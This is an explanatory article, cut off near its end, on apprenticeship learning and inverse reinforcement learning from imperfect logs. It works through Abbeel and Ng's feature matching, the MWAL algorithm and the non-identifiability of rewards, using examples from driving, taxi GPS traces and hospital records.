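# Apprenticeship learning from approximate demonstrations: inferring a reward or policy from imperfect logs of expert behaviour

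## Experts, rewards and what a log records

Apprenticeship learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from demonstrations, which are records of an expert's behaviour. The program receives no score for its attempts and no written statement of the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same records to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of IRL in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control, and researchers have since applied IRL to robots, video games, medical treatment and route planning.

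The classic guarantees assume that demonstrations are faithful samples of what an expert does. In practice many demonstrations come from logs kept for other purposes, such as GPS traces, hospital charts or the click histories of tutoring software. An approximate demonstration is one that differs from what a fully competent expert did or meant to do. The difference can arise when a device records the behaviour, an analyst reconstructs it, the expert carries it out, or someone decides who counts as an expert.

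### A driver and a GPS log

A driver crosses a city every morning with a phone logging the car's position. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a study of route recommendation, describes such trips in a few standard terms. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the road segment the car is on. An *action* is a choice available in that state, here a turn onto another segment. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from home to office. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the driver takes the bridge on four mornings out of five and the tunnel on the fifth, the driver's policy gives the turn towards the bridge a probability of 0.8.

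The *reward* is a number that measures how good or bad a state is for the driver. On a road most rewards are negative, since every segment costs time. *Features* are the measurable properties that go into the reward; Google's include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

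R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a feature of the state s, and each weight w is how much that feature matters relative to the others. For highway driving, the features might include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. This is the practical reason to learn from demonstrations.

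A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total for a trajectory is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Google's road model works without discounting because every trip ends at a destination, but a task with no natural end needs it to keep the total finite. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance that an action leads to each possible next state), a reward and a discount factor.

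A single choice carries some information about the weights, and reward inference combines information from a great many choices. Suppose a driver can reach the office in 20 minutes by the main road, or in 24 by a road that follows the river for 5 km. Each minute subtracts 1 from a route's score, and each riverside kilometre adds w. The river road then scores 5w − 24 and the main road −20. If the driver always picks the better route and takes the river road, w must be at least 0.8.

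### Three things to learn from the same trips

The most direct way to use the trips is to copy the driver's actions. *Behavioural cloning* treats each recorded action as the correct one for its state and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot car that learns to turn right at a particular intersection because the expert did. This does not help the car at an intersection the expert never reached. Small errors also compound, because one wrong turn puts the car on a street missing from the demonstrations, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

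A less literal aim is to find a policy that earns as much as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward. Such a policy may use different streets as long as its total reward is as high. Abbeel and Ng do this by matching the expert's average feature totals. A policy that on average spends as many minutes on the road as the driver, and covers as many riverside kilometres, earns the same reward whatever w is. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the reward itself.

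Recovering the reward is the most ambitious aim and needs the most from the data. Cloning requires examples of what the expert did in the states the learner will meet, and matching the expert's performance requires good averages. Inferring the reward requires choosing one set of weights from the many that fit the same behaviour. In the river example, w = 1 and w = 8 fit equally well. Reward inference also requires information about places the expert avoided. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, point out that an expert who knows an area is bad may avoid it altogether, so the demonstrations hold little information about how bad it is. Finally, reward inference requires a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule by which the demonstrator's reward produces the demonstrator's behaviour. The figure of 0.8 above assumes that the driver always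 picks the better route. A driver who sometimes errs could have taken the river road with a lower w.

People accept these demands for two reasons. The first is that a reward can apply in new situations. Abbeel and Ng call it the most "transferable" definition of a task, and the Google Maps study illustrates the benefit for storage. With S road segments and A turns at each, a table of rewards needs on the order of S × A numbers and serves every destination, with a small fixed change at the destination. A table of policies for every destination needs on the order of S² × A. Google's network has about 200 million segments, so the second table would be about 200 million times larger. Gammelli and colleagues add that an expert's best policy may not be the best for a learner with a different body or different abilities, but the goal can stay the same.

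The other reason is that a reward may reveal what a person values. Drivers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery without stating how much of one they would give up for another. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation on tutoring software and clinical care, Islam (2026) describes some students as oriented towards learning and others towards efficiency, and treats their choices of exercise as evidence of their orientation.

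Both uses depend on getting the weights roughly right. If roadworks add ten minutes to the river road, a driver with w = 1 should take the main road, while a driver with w = 8 should stay on the river road. A reward that reproduces every trip in the log can still lead to the wrong route when conditions differ from those in the log.

### What a correct answer would be

In supervised learning, a *ground-truth label* is the correct answer attached to an example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. For an inferred reward, the label would be the driver's true reward for each road segment, which cannot be looked up. Islam also had no true rewards for the students, and therefore scored each method by how well it predicted the actions of students left out of the training data. This is a reasonable check on a copied policy but a weaker one on a reward, as the roadworks example shows.

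Even for a single action, "correct" can mean several things. A drug infusion in a hospital leaves three records: the physician's order, the nurse's entry in the administration record, and the pump's log. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes a project that compares all three and treats the pump as the "source of truth" for what the patient is receiving. With the pump log, the project can distinguish a documentation error, where the nurse's entry is wrong, from a clinical error, where the patient is getting a rate the prescriber did not intend. The pump log records the dose delivered, but it is no evidence that the patient needed that dose. In an ideal demonstration, the expert would intend the right action, that action would be carried out as intended, and the record would include the information the expert saw when deciding.

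### Four gaps between a log and an ideal demonstration

**The record may differ from what happened.** Castro and colleagues worked with a year of GPS data from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou. About once a minute, the log records each taxi's identity, position and speed, and whether it has a passenger. A taxi travelling at 40 km/h covers roughly 670 metres in a minute and can pass several city junctions, so the log does not record its turns. An analyst has to assign each position to a road segment and work out the actions in between, and can easily choose the wrong road where two run close together. In the commuter's case, mistakenly placing the car on the main road would reverse the inference, because the same calculation would then give a w of at most 0.8.

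Errors in hospital records can be very uneven. Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026) sent a researcher to the bedsides of 27 ventilated children to read the equipment, as described in *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*. The ventilator settings in the electronic record matched almost perfectly. For continuous drug infusions, the record agreed with the pump only about 31% of the time on average, and most of the errors in the administration record were drugs running but not recorded, or recorded but not running. The record may be more accurate than the 31% suggests, because the study accepted entries up to 24 hours away from the observation, and some doses will have changed in between. Recorded dose times can be much more accurate. *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice* reports that 128 of 143 observed doses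 started within 15 minutes of the documented time. The accuracy of the demonstrations therefore depends on which columns of the record supply the states and which supply the actions, and a single error rate for hospital data would hide these differences.

**The log may omit what the expert saw.** *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of highway data filmed from a drone. A driver brakes partly because the tail light of the car in front comes on, but the aerial footage does not show tail lights. A learner trained only on this footage has to attribute the braking to something else, such as the distance between the cars, and imitation can then go wrong even though the driver behaved optimally. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar example involving sound. Drivers react to horns and screeching tyres,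 which a car with only cameras or lidar (laser ranging) does not record.

In a GPS log this gap tends to look like inconsistency. The commuter takes the river on Monday and the main road on Tuesday, from the same state, and the log doesn't record why. Perhaps there was a child to drop off. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and Coelho da Silva, 2021) assumes that drivers always choose optimally and that all the apparent randomness comes from what the observer cannot see. This is a modelling choice, because careless drivers would produce much the same scatter.

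**An expert's actions may differ from what they intended or from what they should have done.** *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts a person who presses the wrong joystick button with one who takes a longer path to the goal. The first person had a sound intention but made a mistake in carrying it out. The second may have acted as intended but still not made the best choice. Abbeel and Ng allow for both failures, since their expert is only "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward.

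In *Evaluation of Intravenous Administration of Anti-Infective Agents and Documentation Quality in Orthopedics*, Dahse, Klimpel and colleagues (2026) provide a rare count of how often treatment differed from what was intended, separate from how often the log was wrong. They checked 5,016 intravenous doses, mostly antibiotics, against the prescriptions and asked the staff responsible about the deviations. Of the 1,135 doses with a discrepancy, 774 had only a documentation problem. Another 275 were not given as prescribed, and the main reasons included that the patient had no working intravenous line, was away from the ward or refused. To a learner, a dose missed for one of these reasons looks like a clinician's decision to withhold the drug.

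Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put omitted information and disturbed actions into one equation:

a = π(s, u) + ε

The recorded action a is what the expert's policy π would choose given the logged state s and some unlogged information u, plus a disturbance ε that the expert neither saw nor chose. In airline pricing, for example, experts set a profit margin using knowledge of seasons and events that the dataset leaves out (u). The final price also depends on operating costs that the experts did not know when they set the margin (ε). A good imitator should try to infer u from the history, because the expert was responding to it, but should not reproduce ε.

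The equation does not cover the harder case, where the expert's own policy is at fault. A driver may take a long detour by mistake or because they like the river, and the trajectory is the same either way. Google's engineers dropped trips that contained loops, had poor GPS quality or were unusually long. This filtering is sensible, but discarding a trip for its length already assumes something about what drivers want. The remaining trips came from people using active navigation, so some presumably reflect the app's suggestion as much as the driver's taste. The engineers acknowledge that even after filtering, their policy will learn some rewards that do not match users' true preferences.

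**The criterion for calling someone an expert may be doubtful.** Islam's tutoring system let students decide whether to solve each problem alone, study a worked example or solve it jointly with the tutor. Islam had no expert students to observe, so he selected some by outcome. He split students into thirds by score, once before training and once after. Students who moved up a group or stayed in the top one counted as near-optimal demonstrators, and 53 of 128 qualified. But 22 of the 53 were in the top third before they started. The learning algorithm imitates these students' choices of how to work on each problem, but their prior knowledge explains their results at least as well as those choices do.

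Castro and colleagues faced the same problem with their taxis. They ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, reasoning that those with a low share "probably have a good passenger-finding strategy". That is probably true on average, but a driver who works the station taxi rank at rush hour will also score well, whatever route he takes to get there.

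## Learning a policy by matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng do not need to know the weights in the expert's reward, because a policy that performs as well as the expert under every possible set of weights also does so under the true weights.

### Why matching averages is enough

The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward that it earns on average. Write w·φ(s) for the reward's weighted sum of features. The value of a policy π is then

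V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

where E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the average. The remaining term, μ(π), is a list of k numbers, one for each feature, and Abbeel and Ng call it the policy's *feature expectations*. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, find the name "somewhat misleading", because each number is an expected discounted total.

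Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever w is, and a near match is almost as good. Let μ_E stand for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that μ(π) lies within a distance ε of them. Then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step requires w to have length at most 1, which Abbeel and Ng ensure by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. This affects only the scale of the reward, since doubling every weight would double the value of every policy and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

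*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows in general terms that a learner can earn the expert's reward without reproducing the expert's whole distribution of behaviour. Matching feature expectations is still more than any single reward requires. If the driver cares only about time, the learner doesn't need to match the riverside kilometres, but a learner that doesn't know w can be safe only by matching every feature. If the true reward also depends on something outside the list of features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest amount of reward that the list leaves out in any state.

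### How the algorithm finds a match

The algorithm requires the features, the expert's trajectories, and a model or simulator of how actions change the state. It uses the states that the expert visited and has no need of the actions. Abbeel and Ng estimate μ_E by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over the trajectories. Their *max-margin* version then runs as follows:

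1. Choose any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

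Step 2 guesses the expert's reward by choosing w to maximise t, subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every policy j in the collection. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem, with the expert's point in one group and the learned policies' points in the other. Step 4 produces an optimal policy for the guessed reward, so the next guess has to be a different reward under which the expert outperforms every policy in the collection.

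When the algorithm stops, for every admissible reward at least one policy in the collection performs at most ε worse than the expert. This holds for the true reward too, but which policy it is depends on the unknown reward weights. A person can inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, a second optimisation can find the weighted average of the μⱼ that is closest to μ_E. The learner then uses the weights in this average as probabilities to draw one policy at the start of each trajectory, and follows that policy to the end. With k features, the mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies.

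A mixture of policies can match the expert on average even if no single trip resembles the expert's. For example, a car could do so by driving too cautiously on half its trips and too aggressively on the rest. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, show how to turn any mixture into one policy of equal value that randomises at each step. The method uses each policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. In each state, the new policy chooses actions in proportion to these frequencies, averaged over the mixture.

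Abbeel and Ng's *projection* version replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a simple geometric update. It keeps a point μ̄, which starts at μ₀. After each new policy, it moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and that policy's feature expectations. The next weight vector is μ_E − μ̄, and its length is the new t.

### One projection step in numbers

Highway driving could be described by two features, time in the right lane and time close to other cars. Multiplying each feature's discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert's shares are (0.6, 0.1) and those of the first, arbitrary policy are (0.2, 0.3).

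The first weight vector is the difference, (0.4, −0.2), with a length of √(0.16 + 0.04) ≈ 0.447. Its weight is positive for the right lane and negative for closeness. Suppose the best policy for this reward has shares of (0.8, 0.2). That policy scores 0.28 under these weights, compared with 0.22 for the expert and 0.02 for the first policy.

The line from the first policy to the second has direction (0.6, −0.1). The point on it nearest to the expert lies a fraction

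α = (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.26 / 0.37 ≈ 0.703

of the way along, at about (0.622, 0.230). This corresponds to using the second policy on 70% of trips and the first on 30%. The distance to the expert has fallen to about 0.132.

The new weight vector is (0.6, 0.1) − (0.622, 0.230) ≈ (−0.022, −0.130), so it mainly penalizes being close to other cars. Both policies spend more time close to other cars than the expert does, and no mixture of the two could correct that, so the next policy has to stay farther away from them.

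The mixture is already guaranteed to score within 0.132 of the expert. If the driver in fact cares only about closeness, with weights (0, −1), the expert scores −0.1 and the mixture −0.23, a gap of 0.13. With weights (0.5, −0.5), the gap is only about 0.05.

The weight on the right lane, however, has changed from clearly positive to slightly negative, because the mixture spends 62% of its time there and the expert spends 60%. The new weights correct this excess. In this algorithm, a weight vector represents the remaining difference between learner and expert, so it can be very unlike what the expert values.

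### How many iterations and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most a number of iterations of order

k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(k / (ε(1 − γ)))

The proof shows that each iteration multiplies the distance to the expert by at most √(k / (k + ε²(1 − γ)²)) until the distance falls below ε. With k = 5 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, this factor is about 0.999, which gives an upper bound of roughly 3,100 iterations. Actual progress can be much faster. The single step above cut the distance by 70%, and Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 iterations.

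In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) explain why the method works on large problems. The feature expectations of all possible mixtures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the learner looks for the point in it nearest to μ_E. The polytope can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, which is exponential in the number of states. The projection version is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that finds the best corner in a given direction without listing them all. Here, finding that corner means solving an ordinary MDP with a known reward. This equivalence removes the logarithm from the iteration bound. Zahavy and colleagues also add steps that take probability away from early policies that turned out to be unhelpful, such as the arbitrary first policy that is still used for 30% of the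 trips above. The number of iterations then grows only with log(1/ε), although the rate depends on the shape of the polytope.

Solving an MDP at every iteration still takes a lot of computation. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by making one small update to the policy and one to the reward in each round. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, keep the projection version's weight vector (expert features minus learner features), but improve a neural-network policy gradually and learn the features from data. Given a single demonstration without recorded actions, their method outperformed its competitors by an average of 16% across ten simulated control tasks. Its success depends on the learned features being rich enough to express the expert's reward. Their experiments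 support this assumption, but they cannot guarantee that it holds in general.

The number of demonstrations matters more for anyone working from a log. Abbeel and Ng show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy comes within ε of the expert if the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The argument splits the permitted error equally between sampling and the algorithm. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of m independent trajectories is far from the true value of one feature. Adding up these chances over k features produces the logarithm in the formula, and converting errors in single features into a distance produces the factor k. For k = 5, ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,000 × ln 200, or about 5,300 trajectories.

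This number is sufficient but not necessary. Syed and Schapire prove a bound that grows with ln k instead of k ln k, and believe that their analysis also applies to the projection version. However, *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, learning from features alone requires on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, so halving the permitted error can quadruple the data required. All these results concern random sampling error, and more trajectories do not remove a bias in how the log records the features.

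### A gridworld and five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could move in the four compass directions, but 30% of its moves sent it in a random direction instead. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, each with its own feature, and gave about one region in ten a positive reward. The expert followed the optimal policy. The two versions of the algorithm approached the expert's feature expectations at similar speeds, though the projection version was slightly faster.

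Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three simpler methods. The first repeated the expert's action in states the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. In each region, the second always took the expert's most frequent action there, and the third took each action as often as the expert had. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than any of them, and needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had a reward.

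The comparison favours apprenticeship learning in two ways. The algorithm had an exact model of the grid, which the copying methods did not use. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by whichever policy in its collection did best under the true reward, and a user without that reward could not identify that policy.

The second experiment used a simulated highway on which the learner's car always travels at 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm learned each style from that single recording of 1,200 time steps. The figure of 5,300 trajectories is much larger because it has to cover the worst case. Two minutes of highway driving also contain many similar encounters with other cars, so one recording can give fairly stable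 averages.

Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Abbeel and Ng inspected the policies and chose one for each driving style instead of mixing them. The table gives the share of time in collision and six of the weights that produced the chosen policy. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

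| Style | Time in collision, demonstrated / learned | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0.01% | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
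| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane: ignore and hit other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

The learned policies reproduced every driving style, including the dangerous ones. Most of the weights make sense. For example, the weight on collisions is negative for the two nice drivers and positive for the two nasty ones.

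The last two rows show how much the weights depend on context. Both demonstrations spent 6.0% of the time in collision, but the collision weight is 0.108 for the right-lane nasty driver and 0.009 for the middle-lane driver. The right-lane driver was off the road 71% of the time and had to seek out cars to hit. The middle-lane driver hit cars just by staying in lane, so a strong preference for the middle lane, with a weight of 0.813, is almost enough to explain the collisions. A collision weight near zero fairly describes someone who ignores other cars, but it would be dangerous to use as a reward for a car in different traffic. A driver who wanted to avoid the other cars but could not see them might have produced the same demonstration.

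Abbeel and Ng guarantee the policy's performance but not the accuracy of the reward weights. As the algorithm removes differences between the learner and the expert, it also removes the evidence that would single out one reward. In the projection version, a perfect match gives a weight vector of zero. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a suboptimal expert can produce the same result in the max-margin version, because there may be no reward under which the expert beats every alternative. The policy can still match the expert in that case, including the expert's mistakes.

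### Doing better than a poor expert

Syed and Schapire object to this last property because matching makes the apprentice do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". Their remedy uses what people often know in advance about whether each feature is good or bad. Almost everyone agrees that collisions are bad, for example, even though few people could say exactly how much a collision should count against a minute saved.

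They define every feature so that more of it is better, and require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. They then treat the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the apprentice compares least favourably with the expert. The apprentice therefore tries to make its smallest advantage over the expert as large as possible. It can always get zero by copying the expert, so v* is never negative. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive, and the apprentice is certain to do better than the expert without knowing the weights.

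If the second feature in the two-feature example is time clear of other cars instead of time close to them, the expert's shares become (0.6, 0.9). A policy with shares of (0.7, 0.95), if one is possible, would beat the expert by at least 0.05 under any non-negative weights, whereas feature matching would push the learner back towards (0.6, 0.9). But if the driver disliked the right lane, the weight on that feature would be negative and the extra time there would be a loss. Syed and Schapire advise anyone unsure of a weight's sign to include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero and reduces the method to feature matching.

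Their algorithm, *multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning* (MWAL), starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's. It then multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the better the policy did on that feature, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Over the rounds, this shifts weight to the features on which the policies fall short of the expert. After T rounds the algorithm returns an equal mixture of the T policies. The number of rounds required grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

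Syed and Schapire tested both methods on a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove at top speed, indifferent to collisions, and had 1.1 per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate, while MWAL kept the top speed and reduced collisions to 0.5 per second. This improvement goes beyond MWAL's guarantee, because no policy can beat this expert on speed and v* is therefore zero. MWAL probably improved on the expert because it never reduces a weight all the way to zero, so having fewer collisions still increases the reward it optimizes if the other features don't get worse.

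A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The projection algorithm copied this too. MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures, but its results on all three reported measures were the same when Syed and Schapire gave it no expert. The good result came from the signs of the features, with no visible contribution from the bad demonstrations.

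Syed, Bowling and Schapire later used three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. Over 10,000 random choices of the true weights, the fast expert averaged 8.25 and its MWAL apprentice averaged 9.83. A much quicker method based on linear programming has the same theoretical guarantee but averaged 8.84. It raises the apprentice's smallest advantage over the expert but has no rule for choosing among policies that tie on that measure, so it can miss easy improvements. Both apprentices equalled the expert when the true weights were those for which the expert was optimal.

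Knowing the signs is not enough if the list of features is incomplete. Suppose an analyst records only travel time for the commuter who takes 24 minutes by the river instead of 20 by the main road. The apprentice will choose the main road and, measured by travel time alone, improve on the expert by four minutes. If the analyst adds riverside kilometres as a good feature, the main road has 5 km less of it than the expert's route, so the apprentice stays by the river.

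## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour, and how one is chosen

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can perform as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward. Anyone who wants the reward itself, to plan under new conditions or to learn what the expert values, must work out which rewards could have produced the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the exact set of such rewards for an expert who always acts optimally, and this set is always infinite.

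### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state and write the rewards of all the states as a vector R. Let P₁ be the matrix whose rows give the chances of reaching each next state after the expert's action. The value V of following the expert forever satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Let Pₐ be the corresponding matrix for some other action a. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if

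(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state and for every alternative a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the condition for general readers, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it. The expert collects the current state's reward whatever the next action is, so that reward cancels from the comparison. The condition then says that the expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

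If every entry of R is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. Every action then earns the same reward, so whatever the expert does is optimal.

In a less trivial case, suppose a taxi driver decides each hour whether to wait at the station or the airport next, and always chooses the station. The matrix condition then reduces to R(station) ≥ R(airport), whatever the discount factor. Rewards of 1 for the station and 0 for the airport satisfy it, as do 1,000 and −1,000, or −5 and −5. Half of all possible pairs of rewards fit this driver's behaviour, and another year of observing the same choices would not rule any of them out.

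Ng and Russell use two heuristics to choose among the candidates. First, they look for rewards that make the expert's action beat the next best action by as much as possible, and limit the size of the rewards so that the gap cannot grow forever. Second, they penalise large rewards, which tends to leave most states at zero. Linear programming can efficiently find the best reward by these criteria. For the taxi driver, a limit of 1 and no penalty on size would give the station 1 and the airport −1. The driver's behaviour shows only that the station has the higher reward. The airport gets −1 because the first heuristic maximises the gap, and the driver may in fact find it almost as good as the station.

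### The feasible reward set

More recent theory keeps all the candidate rewards. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour under a stated assumption about the demonstrator. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines it for an optimal expert as the set of rewards under which the expert's policy earns the maximum possible total reward. A looser version includes rewards under which the expert falls short of the maximum by a known amount.

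The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is certain to include the true one only if the assumption about the expert's behaviour is correct. More demonstrations give a better estimate of the expert's policy, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

Real logs are consistent with more rewards, because they cover only the states the expert visited. In states the expert avoided, almost any reward fits, as long as it is too low to have made a detour there worthwhile.

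The set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour is also hard to compute. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn it efficiently when the number of states is very large. They propose replacing the yes-or-no test of whether a reward fits with a degree of compatibility, measured by how close the expert's policy comes to the highest total achievable under that reward. This makes large problems tractable, but it only scores the rewards and doesn't choose one.

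### Three changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because different rewards can rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on a theorem about when this happens. For a fixed environment and discount factor, two rewards give the same ranking if and only if one can be turned into the other by one or more of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

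Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like pricing the driver's time in pence instead of pounds. In the river road example, w = 1 and w = 8 are both in the feasible set of a driver who always takes that road, but they give different best routes once roadworks add ten minutes, so neither reward is a rescaled copy of the other.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

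R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a bridge has a potential of 10, while every other road segment has a potential of zero. Driving onto the bridge adds 9 to the reward. Driving off it subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so every trip that starts elsewhere keeps its old total. In general, shaping changes the total of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so it doesn't change which trajectory is best. But someone who reads the shaped reward one road at a time would conclude that the driver likes getting onto the bridge and dislikes leaving it.

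In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping and does not change the best policy. On a road network where trips end at a destination, it can change which route is best. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, notes that constant shifts are harmless only when something controls the length of the episode. If each road segment has a reward of −1 and an analyst adds 2 to every reward, each segment then earns +1, and driving in circles increases the total reward.

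*Redistribution over next states* applies when the reward may depend on where an action leads. It changes the rewards for individual outcomes but preserves the average for each action in each state. Suppose that pressing a button always opens a door and nothing else does. One reward gives a point for pressing the button, and another gives a point when the door opens. Every policy earns the same under both, so a person who presses the button could be pursuing either. If someone then rewires the door so that only a lever opens it, the best policy under the first reward is still to press the button, but under the second it is to pull the lever.

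A less drastic change is enough. Suppose the button opens the door 90% of the time and the true reward is 1 for an open door and 0 for a closed one. Pressing is then worth 0.9 on average. A reward of 0 for an open door and 9 for a closed one also makes pressing worth 0.9. If wear reduces the button's success rate to 80%, the value of pressing falls to 0.8 under the true reward but rises to 1.8 under the alternative.

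*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Wherever the transition probabilities change, some redistribution of the true reward will give the actions any chosen values in the new environment. This is possible because the old and new probabilities impose two separate equations on the rewards for the outcomes, and there are always at least two outcomes to adjust. An inferred reward known only up to redistribution therefore comes with no guarantee where the environment has changed.

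An analyst can exclude redistribution by assuming that the reward does not depend on the next state. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can credit the pressing, while one that depends only on the state can credit the open door, and the log provides no evidence for choosing between them. Observing the same person after the rewiring would provide such evidence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that demonstrations from several environments guarantee transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the reward remains partly unidentified.

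### Maximum entropy: reading the size of a preference

An expert who always takes the better option shows which option is better, but not by how much. Most logs also don't fit this description well. Suppose the commuter takes the river road on 80% of mornings and the main road on the other 20%. If the commuter always chose the better route, they would use both only if the two were equally good. This gives 5w − 24 = −20, so w = 0.8, and a 99-to-1 split would give the same answer.

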